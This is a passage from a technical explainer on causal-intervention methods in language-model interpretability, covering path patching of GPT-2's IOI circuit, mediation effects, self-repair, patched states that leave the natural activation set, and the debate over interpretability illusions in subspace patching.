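Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. A path runs from a sender, which is one attention head, to a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final state of the residual stream. The original prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence, and the new prompt has three unrelated names in place of its names. The method takes four forward passes:

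1. Run the new prompt and record all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and record all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its original output. Let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute. Save the value that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more and change only the receiver, giving it the saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the unedited run.

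In the small network, let x = 1 be the original input and x = 3 the new one. With A as sender and B as receiver, the third pass sets A to 3 and saves B = 6. The fourth pass returns A to 1 and sets B to 6, so Y is 7. If Y is the receiver instead, the third pass freezes B at 2 and gives the final answer, Y = 5, so no fourth pass is needed.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the path from each head to the logits and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, contributed most to the right name. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which affected the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Two more rounds of patching identified heads that detect a repeated name and heads that record the previous token. The finished circuit has 26 heads. Ordinary patching would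 have found many of the same heads, but it wouldn't have shown that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium and found much the same circuit. They then traced the circuit for a second task, naming the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%), though this figure depends on their cut-off, the top 2% of heads at each stage. Their next experiment is better evidence that the tasks share a circuit. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but sent a noisy signal. When they adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does on IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

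### What counts as direct

Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so they count a path from a head through three MLPs to the logits as direct. In the small network, suppose A is the sender and Y the output. With the same equations, the direct effect of A is 2 if B is an attention head, because the third pass freezes it, and 6 if B is an MLP, because the third pass recomputes it.

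*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that the phrase "the direct effect" is misleading, because an effect is direct only relative to a chosen set of mediators. In the IOI work, that set leaves out the MLPs, although they matter to the task. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them left GPT-2 small unable to do the task. The circuit diagram shows only attention heads, so some of its arrows may include computation that MLPs do between those heads.

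Normalisation raises the same question. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4) and one head wrote half of it, (1.5, 2). RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If we remove the head's output and recompute the normalisation, the remaining (1.5, 2) also becomes (0.85, 1.13), so the head seems to have no direct effect. If we freeze the scale at its original value, the result is (0.42, 0.57), and the head accounts for half of the output. The two measurements differ less in practice, because real heads write far less than half of the stream and their outputs don't point exactly along it. But a direct effect measured with normalisation recomputed still includes part of the network's response to the edit.

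*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) defined the direct effect more narrowly. Poonia and Jain asked Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions while it played personas such as "good student" or "Asian student", and patched activations between personas. To measure a component's direct effect, they exchanged its output in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, so the change could not affect any later MLP or head. Only MLP layers near the end had a direct effect. Patching the early layers 1–3 still had a large total effect, so they called that effect purely indirect. Under a rule that lets MLPs recompute, any part of it that ran only through later MLPs would count as direct.

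They computed the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. By Pearl's theorem, this gives the indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign flipped. In the drug example, subtraction gives 1, while the natural indirect effect is 0. Subtraction counts any effect that requires both paths as indirect, which is a legitimate convention as long as the result isn't compared with an indirect effect measured by patching.

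### Testing any set of paths

The original method handles paths between a sender and its receivers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output. The researcher hypothesizes that certain paths are important, then sends the original input along those paths and a different input along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

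To do this, they rewrite the network as a tree. Wherever several components use the same value, each gets its own copy of the computation that produced it, all the way back to the input. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input. The small network becomes

Y = x₀ + 2x₁

where x₀ feeds the path from A straight to Y and x₁ feeds the path through B. With x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 1 the output is 5, and with the values swapped it is 7. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream, has four paths:

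Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ wrote, we change only x₃. We couldn't do this in the original graph, because any change to f₀ would also reach the output directly.

The number of paths doubles with each layer of this kind. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) paths, even without counting heads and token positions separately. Researchers therefore describe paths in groups. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also feed the same alternative input to all the unimportant paths, which keeps those paths consistent with one another. The edited run still mixes two inputs wherever an important path meets an unimportant one.

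The method was tested on induction, which means completing a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B", in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard explanation, a first head records at each position which token came before it. A second head, the induction head, looks for the position that follows an earlier "A" and copies the token there. Each hypothesis's score measured how much it reduced the average error in the loss, where 0% means it did no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means it matched the model on every example.

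| Paths included | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also first-layer heads reading the same token | 48.6% |
| Also matches on several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also a general tendency to repeat earlier tokens | 73.5% |

Separate claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values had scored 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1%, so the joint test was much harder to pass. The standard explanation describes something the model does, but the same heads also use several other routes. A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, not that they are the only ones in use. For example, if a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them scores 100%.

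### One node, two values

Freezing variables is not always enough to isolate a path, because two paths can share a variable but require different values of it. Suppose we want the effect of x on Y in the small network along the path x → A → Y, without the path x → A → B → Y. When x changes from 1 to 3, Y should receive A = 3, but B should still receive A = 1, as though x had not changed.

Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it must carry its value under one treatment along one path and its value under the other treatment along the other path. In populations of patients, this makes the effect impossible to measure. Suppose that x, A and B are each 0 or 1, that B copies A, and that Y is 1 only if A and B differ. In one population, x has no influence on A, and half of the patients have A = 1 regardless of x. In the other, x reverses A for everyone, and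 half have A = 1 when x = 0. A trial that randomises x finds A = 1 in half of each treatment group in both populations, and Y is always 0. Setting A or B directly doesn't distinguish the populations, because the equations for B and Y are the same in both. But the effect along x → A → Y is 0 for everyone in the first population and 1 for everyone in the second. To tell them apart, one would need to see the same patient's A under both treatments in the same circumstances.

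An ordinary natural direct effect doesn't need this. If nothing else affects both the mediator and the outcome, and the treatment is effectively random, Pearl shows that

natural direct effect = Σ_z [E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x*, z)] P(z | x*)

This is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value z of the mediator is under the reference treatment. The outcomes and the weights can come from different groups of patients. Pearl left open which path effects could be recovered from data in this way, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered the question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states their result that, in a model with no hidden variables, an effect along chosen paths is identifiable if and only if those paths have no recanting witness. Medical statisticians still have to work around this limit. *On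 the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) deals with an exposure that changes an intermediate variable, which then affects both the mediator and the outcome. Two of the four path effects in that setting can't be estimated without stronger assumptions.

In a neural network we can compute all of them. We run both inputs, record both values of A, and give one to Y and the other to B. Pearl defines path effects this way, by choosing which inputs each equation receives rather than by setting variables. The fourth pass of path patching also does this, giving the receiver a stream that contains the sender's new output while every other component gets the old output. No input to the network produces that state. Clamping the sender doesn't either, because a clamp sends the same value everywhere.

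*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* doubts that natural effects often correspond to anything one could do to a patient. Pearl defends them by arguing that some policies do block a single path. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women must come from qualifications. In a neural network, code can block any path, so the practical objection does not apply. It is still an open question in each case whether the altered network resembles the one people actually use.

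### Letting the rest of the network respond

Freezing the other heads also hides how they would react. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three known name movers with averages over sentences with unrelated names, and let the rest of the model recompute. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching to the logits in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly before the removal were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help. They selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mainly follow the subject. They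 guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but did not test this.

These backups are hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

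Self-repair is the general name for this kind of compensation. McGrath and colleagues reported it in 2023 at the level of whole layers in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. According to Ahmad and colleagues, part of their explanation was that late MLPs erase the top token. If those MLPs respond to how strongly earlier layers promote the token, removing an earlier layer gives them less to erase. Rushing and Nanda (2024) used a simple measure:

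change in logit ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

For example, if a head directly contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, self-repair is 1.4, or 70% of the direct effect. This is about the share that Heimersheim and Nanda quote from McGrath and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to normalisation, which scales up the rest of the stream when a head's output disappears, without any backup component. They traced another part to a small number of neurons that erase less after the head is removed.

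*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied this measure while fine-tuning a model on IOI and found that self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly. The paper suggests that training adds backup heads, but it tested only one head. The formula also gives the absolute amount of self-repair, which could increase when a head's own contribution grows during training, even if the fraction recovered stays the same.

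The trigger for this response is still unclear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, in the language model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one by one, the backups contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect. The researchers then compared removing the retrieval heads entirely with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. The backups responded to the full removal but hardly at all to the cut, while the suppressing heads did respond to the cut. So the suppressing heads probably respond to the retrieval heads' output itself, while the backups depend on some change that reaches them through other components. A researcher who used only path patching from retrieval heads to backups would have found almost no connection between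 them.

The release of suppression fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that much apparent repair is opposition that was present all along. They cite Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those in its favour. This shows that opposition is normal, but not that it shrinks when the signal does. Ahmad and colleagues tested for that shrinkage directly in their dose experiments, and on IOI all seven heads that fitted their dose formula were counterweights. Head 10.7's change of sign is compatible with their view, because the formula allows a head to make a positive contribution of its own once the opposition has gone. The Pythia result suggests that there is also a second process, since the backups there did not respond to the loss of direct input.

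### When to freeze and when to recompute

| Question | Freeze | Let recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Does head A affect head B's query? | All other heads, until the new query is known | Everything after head B |
| What does a component write straight into the logits? | Everything after it, including MLPs | The final normalisation, or nothing |
| What will the model do without this component? | Nothing | Everything |
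| Which components compensate for its loss? | Run once with later components frozen | Run again with them free, and compare |

Path patching and knockout can give very different results for the same heads. In path patching, the name movers contributed most to the right name, but in the knockout the model did almost as well without them. Both results are correct. The path patching result is needed to explain an ordinary prediction, because the name movers did supply the answer in that run. Anyone who plans to delete the heads needs the knockout result, because the edited model will recompute everything downstream.

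Researchers commonly freeze some components and recompute others, and each choice has drawbacks. Recomputing the MLPs, as Wang and colleagues did, lets them process the sender's new output, but it counts their effect as part of the connection between two heads. Freezing the attention patterns, as in attribution graphs, makes the remaining computation easier to divide into parts but leaves out any effect on where the heads attend. Unfreezing the components in groups and checking when the output changes helps locate the path. For example, if the effect appears only after the MLPs are recomputed, the path runs through them.

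A researcher can check whether direct and indirect effects can be treated as separate amounts. This takes four runs: the original and new inputs without edits, the new input with the mediator frozen, and the original input with the mediator patched. Subtracting the direct and indirect effects from the total effect leaves the part that needs both routes at once. In the small network, that remainder is 6 − 2 − 4 = 0. For Pearl's patient, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, the entire effect of the drug.

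## How separating coupled variables misleads

The small network passes the four-run check because its output is a plain sum. One extra unit is enough to change that. Keep A = x and B = 2A, and add a unit H:

H = ReLU(2A − B − 1), Y = A + B + H

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Since B equals 2A on every natural input, the expression in brackets is always −1 and H is always 0. The networks with and without H therefore give the same output on every natural input, so nobody could tell them apart by running them normally.

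| Run | A | B | H | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | |
| x = 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | +6, total |
| A at 3, B frozen at 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | +5, natural direct |
| A at 1, B patched to 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | +4, natural indirect |

Adding H raises the direct effect from 2 to 5, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 9, although the total effect is 6. The extra 3 comes from H, which responds to a mismatch between A and B that only the experimenter can create. Pearl's relation between the effects can't be used to detect this, because it holds in any network. Here, returning B from 6 to 2 while A stays at 3 lowers Y by 1, and 5 − (−1) = 6.

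The four-run check leaves a remainder of 6 − 5 − 4 = −3, which is a warning. But an ordinary interaction also leaves a remainder, as it did for Pearl's patient, and a second silent unit can cancel that remainder. Let G = ReLU(B − 2A − 1) and Y = A + B + H − G. The direct effect is still 5, but the indirect effect falls to 1, because G is 3 when A is 1 and B is 6. The two effects now add up to 6 with no remainder, although in the ordinary computation they are 2 and 4.

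Smaller edits sometimes help. With B frozen at 2, raising A from 1 to 1 + d changes Y by d + ReLU(2d − 1). The slope is 1 up to d = 0.5, as it would be without H, and 3 beyond that. Testing several values of d would reveal the bend. But this depends on the −1 inside H, which keeps H at zero for small d. If H were ReLU(2A − B), the slope would be 3 from the start, with no bend.

The figure of 5 correctly predicts the result of holding B at 2 and raising A to 3, but it is wrong as an account of how the change from x = 1 to x = 3 ordinarily affects the output, because H plays no part in that. The experiment can even create a route from A to the output that no natural input uses. If Y = B + H, the output depends only on B for every natural input, yet raising A to 3 with B frozen still raises Y by 3.

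### Why mixed states leave the natural set

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to avoid mismatched values when patching neurons. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. One state lies at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). Replacing the first neuron's value in the top state with its value from the right-hand state gives (r, r). This new state is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc.

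This is the worst case for a disc. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of randomly chosen pairs give a patched state outside it. Tighter coupling makes departures more common. When the natural states form a line, as they do for A and B, patching B alone from any input with a different x moves the state off the line.

The paper also proves which sets of natural states are safe, meaning that swapping coordinates between natural states always gives another natural state. Take any list of values, one per coordinate, each of which occurs in some natural state. In a safe set, we can build this list by starting from a state that has the first value, copying in the second value from a state that has it, then the third, and so on. Each step gives a natural state, so the finished list is one too. The safe sets are therefore those that contain every combination of individually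 natural values, which mathematicians call Cartesian products. If a safe set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Convexity matters here because a set of separate points can also be safe. The four natural states of the earlier two-neuron network form a tilted square, but after the 20-degree rotation they are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so every swap gives another natural state. Choosing better coordinates can therefore remove the problem, but not for a disc, which has the same shape in every rotation.

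The theorem doesn't establish how often a given experiment leaves the set, or whether leaving it affects the network. Grant and colleagues found departures from the set with three common methods in language models, and tried to reduce them with a training penalty.

### A patch that works through a silent unit

A common edit adds the average difference between two classes of activations, in the hope of turning one class into the other. Grant and colleagues built a network in which this edit appears to work but uses the wrong unit. It takes an activation of four numbers, h1 to h4, and computes three hidden units:

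u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is u1 + u2 + u3, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The edit adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
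|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched activations count as class A, and their scores match those of natural class-A activations, so a researcher who looked only at the output would report success. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from u3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but becomes active and affects behaviour after an intervention. u3 is one example, and H in the small network is another.

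Case 2 is less clear-cut. The patched activation turns on u1, as natural class-A activations do. However, 0.25 of u1's input comes from h4, which is left over from class B and is 0 in every natural class-A activation. Without that input, u1 would be 0 and the edit would fail.

As a control, Grant and colleagues project the patched activations onto the set of weighted averages of class-A activations. The flip disappears, which they take as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused it. The control is weaker evidence than it appears, because both patched activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the class-A average, which the network scores 0. No other point between the two class-A activations scores 0, because u1 is positive on one side of the average and u2 is positive on the other. The control would therefore remove the flip for any edit that projects exactly to the class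 average, whether or not the edit used a hidden pathway.

Clamping u3 at 0 during the patched run is a more specific test. This removes the flip in case 1 but not in case 2, so u3 caused the flip only in case 1. Grant and colleagues also suggest auditing which ReLU units are active, which would have identified u3 without further intervention. Such an audit would miss case 2, where the same units are active as in a natural class-A run.

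### Changes that appear only in another context

An edit can also look harmless because the experiment never tests the context in which it matters. Grant and colleagues extend the network with three output scores and a context variable c, which another part of the model supplies:

A: u1 + u2 + 0.5u3

B: 0.25

C: u3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and the earlier letter wins a tie. For the patched activation in case 1, where u3 is 0.5, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A as long as c is at most 0.75, and C above that. On natural activations u3 is 0, so C can't win until c exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues mention only the safer bound of 1.)

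Suppose every test prompt has a value of c near 0. The patch turns B into A each time, so nothing looks wrong. A later user runs the same edit where c is 1 and gets C, an answer that no natural activation would produce in that context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, an edit that leaves behaviour unchanged in the contexts tested but alters it in others.

Grant and colleagues accept that a researcher can't test every context. They recommend reporting any departure that later computations can detect, and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. In this example, varying the names or wording of the prompts would help only if it also changed c. Reading u3 would reveal the problem in a single run, even with c at 0.

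### When a divergent state does no harm

Some departures have no effect downstream. The null-space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. The edited state h + v may be one that no input produces, but the next layer receives the same input as it would without v. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to a whole stretch of network, which they write as a function ψ. Its behavioural null-space is the set of changes v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every state x under study.

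They also describe a case where later layers use only the sign of a variable. Suppose a and b rise together, with a = 1 and b = 2 on some inputs and a = 4 and b = 8 on others. Patching the lower b into the second kind of input gives a = 4 and b = 2, a pair that never occurs naturally. If later layers use only the sign of b, the output doesn't change. This correctly indicates that these layers ignore the size of b, and the researcher needed an unnatural pair to find that out.

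Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, and an edit raises one input by 5 and lowers the other by 5. The sum stays the same, so the edit can't mislead anyone about the unit's output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much each input contributes. Similarly, if an edit changes the activations at layer 12 without changing the final answer, it is harmless to a claim about the answer but not to a claim about layer 12.

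Grant and colleagues conclude that no complete list of harmless departures can exist independently of the claims, because changing the claim can change the list. They add that a researcher may want to edit a null-space deliberately, to check that it really has no effect. A researcher therefore has to state the claim before judging the edit. The mean-difference patch is good evidence that "the model can be made to answer A" but poor evidence that "the model recognises class A by this difference", because in case 1 the answer came from a unit that no class-A activation uses.

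### The dispute over subspace patching

The best-known argument about such cases concerns patches to a single direction in activation space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, begin with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h2 + h3

The value h1 varies with the input, but nothing downstream uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The value h2 is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

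Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The two runs differ along this direction because h1 differs, but the patch moves the activation along the whole direction, which raises both h1 and h2 by 2. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 alone also gives 5. The test therefore can't distinguish h3, which carries the signal, from a direction that combines h1, which no later computation uses, with h2, which never varies.

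A patch can change the output only if the activation along the patched direction differs between the two runs and the direction can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that the difference can come from one part of the direction (the disconnected part) and the effect on the output from an unrelated part (the dormant part). They prove that the effect is largest when the direction contains equal amounts of the two.

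They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the name's position, one in the layer's hidden units and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names, where a fall of more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead on average.

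| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

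The output matrix of MLP 8 turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Replacing the entire layer slightly favored the right name. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers.

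In their most informative experiment, they trained a direction on the hidden units of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was larger than with the real MLP. The search can therefore succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about the task, provided the layer receives the relevant information and can write to the residual stream. They expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

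Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They accept that such directions will be common, because nothing keeps a layer's natural variation out of the next matrix's null-space. They see this as a fact about how networks represent information, one that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

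They also argue that the null-space test rejects good directions. In the copying network, everyone agrees that h3 carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the remainder alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, which loses 80% of the effect, so the test makes the correct direction look like an illusion.

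That loss occurs because the remainder has a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which restores the full effect. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim, made in a footnote, that rescaling would increase the loss.

With the length corrected, the test still fails in this network. The remainder of the suspect direction (1, 1, 0) also points along (0, 2, 1), so that direction recovers its full effect too. With a single output, only one direction lies outside the null-space, so the test can't distinguish the two candidates. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such dimensions, which gives the test more ways to distinguish candidates.

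Being off the natural set doesn't distinguish the candidates either, because both patches leave it. Natural states in this network have the form (x, 0, x). Patching h3 alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the departure is harmless because nothing reads h1. The other patch gives (3, 2, 1), which makes h2 active even though it is zero in every natural state. Grant and colleagues draw this distinction between departures in a null-space and departures that activate a hidden pathway.

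Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the metric, which is that a patch could halve the logit difference without changing any answer, by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Patching the direction in MLP 8 flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. But the model starts from an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% fall in that difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a real loss of confidence even though the answer stays the same.

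Their results also show the limits of counting flipped answers. They reproduced the main figures, with about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They then searched each attention head in layer 8 separately and got 0% for all of them, including the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. Several heads together scored much higher. A component with a low score may therefore still play a real role that it shares with others.

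The objections of Wu and colleagues are stronger on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT2-XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained and tested on one pair only has to produce the other prompt's answer, so its success is not evidence of how the model stores facts. They would require training on many examples and testing on different ones. The IOI experiment already met that standard, since its test set used new names and sentence templates.

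Makelov and colleagues show that patching one of these factual directions is closely related to rank-one editing, which changes a fact by slightly altering one layer's weights. Earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A dormant route through the layer would explain this. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact was stored.

### A coupled pair that cancels

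The copying network has another description, and both sides give a version of it. Let S = h1 + h2 and D = h2 − h1. Then 2h2 is S + D, and the output is

y = S + D + h3 = x − x + x

On natural inputs, S is a copy of x and D is its negative, so the two cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0) replaces S and leaves D unchanged, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. The algebra alone gives no reason to prefer either copy of x, S or h3, to the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, and Wu and colleagues treat several causal descriptions of the example as correct.

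Makelov and colleagues prefer the view that, in a real model, MLP 8 takes no meaningful part in the task. They argue that individually strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common, and that it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part. They also assume that heads and MLPs are sensible units of explanation, because other research has found that these components do different kinds of work. Treating MLP 8 and the S-inhibition heads as a single unit would make the case for an illusion much weaker.

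Grant and colleagues also think exact cancellation is unlikely, because it would normally require two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other. They allow an exception when the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. That exception may be important in practice, because patching experiments often use prompts that differ in a single respect, such as the order of two names. On such narrow data, two directions can cancel even if they wouldn't on ordinary text.

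One can test for a cancelling pair by patching both members together. In the copying network, taking h1 and h2 from the run with x = 5 gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar test on a 100-dimensional subspace of MLP 8. Patching the subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%. When they split each of its directions into a null-space part and a remainder, and patched all the parts as separate dimensions, the drop shrank to 17%. The same procedure in the residual stream changed the drop from 190% to 200%.

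These results make it fairly clear that most of the MLP effect depends on separating variables that normally change together. Wu and colleagues don't refute this, and mainly dispute how to interpret it. They would count a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want to know how the model does the task on ordinary inputs. For that purpose, the random-weight experiment is hard to rebut, because a direction that is available without any learning is little evidence of what the layer learned. They recommend running such searches in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the edited position through an earlier connection, and checking which components write and read the direction.

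### Variables tied by definition

So far the experimenter could set each coupled variable separately, even if no input would do so, but some variables don't allow this. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol. They treat it as the sum of LDL, which in the example promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Raising total cholesterol by 30 could mean adding 30 to LDL, adding 30 to HDL, or any mixture that sums to 30. These have different effects on the heart, so "the effect of raising total cholesterol by 30" has no single value.

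If risk depends on a × LDL + b × HDL, the effect of changing total cholesterol is well defined only when a = b. An observational study can still find a stable relation between total cholesterol and disease, because LDL and HDL occur in certain proportions in the population. That relation won't predict the effect of a drug that changes the proportions.

The philosopher James Woodward rules out such sets of variables with a condition he calls independent fixability. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting all the others to any of theirs. Total cholesterol, LDL and HDL fail this condition because fixing two of them determines the third, so it makes no sense to ask what effect total cholesterol has while LDL and HDL are held fixed. Woodward advises letting variables that are tied by definition change along with the one being manipulated.

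A and B in the small network pass this test. B is normally 2A because the network computes it that way, not by definition, so an experimenter can override it. The problem with freezing B comes from H, and being able to fix A and B independently does not prevent it.

Only some features read from the same activation can be set independently. If three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third reading is always the sum of the other two, as with the cholesterol variables. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 such readings can be set independently. A list of tens of thousands of linear features must therefore contain many that can't be changed while all the others are held fixed.

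Two features along different directions satisfy the condition, but an instruction to change one of them is still ambiguous. With the earlier overlapping pair, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding (5, 0) raises the first reading by 5 and the second by 3, while adding (5, −3.75) raises the first by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. Both edits fit the description "raise feature 1 by 5", but a later layer that reads the second coordinate would respond only to the second edit. The ambiguity is in the description, since the experimenter knows exactly which vector the code added and can report it, unlike a doctor who prescribes a change in total cholesterol.

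Holding the second feature fixed also requires a larger edit. If the angle between the directions is θ, the shortest edit that moves one reading by 5 and leaves the other unchanged has length 5 ÷ sin θ, which is 6.25 for this pair. If the directions were nearly parallel, with a dot product of 0.99, the length would be about 35. Such an edit still exists, but it is seven times as large as the change it was meant to make and far more likely to reach a state that the network never produces.

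Independent fixability therefore settles only the extreme case, in which no edit can separate the features. When an edit can separate them, a researcher has to choose between letting an overlapping feature move and making a larger edit to keep it still. If the two features always rise together on natural inputs, letting the second move with the first is usually the better way to learn what the network ordinarily does. To learn whether later layers respond to the first feature alone, the researcher has to separate the two, and should then check for units that respond only when they are separated.

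## Clamping features from sparse dictionaries

Researchers routinely change one dictionary feature and leave the rest alone, even though the readings along tens of thousands of directions can't all be set independently. This is possible because a dictionary treats features as terms in a sum, and any one term can change without the others. But the network computes only the total, so the edit reaches later layers as an added vector, and they respond to it along every direction they read.

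### Sparse autoencoders and the error term

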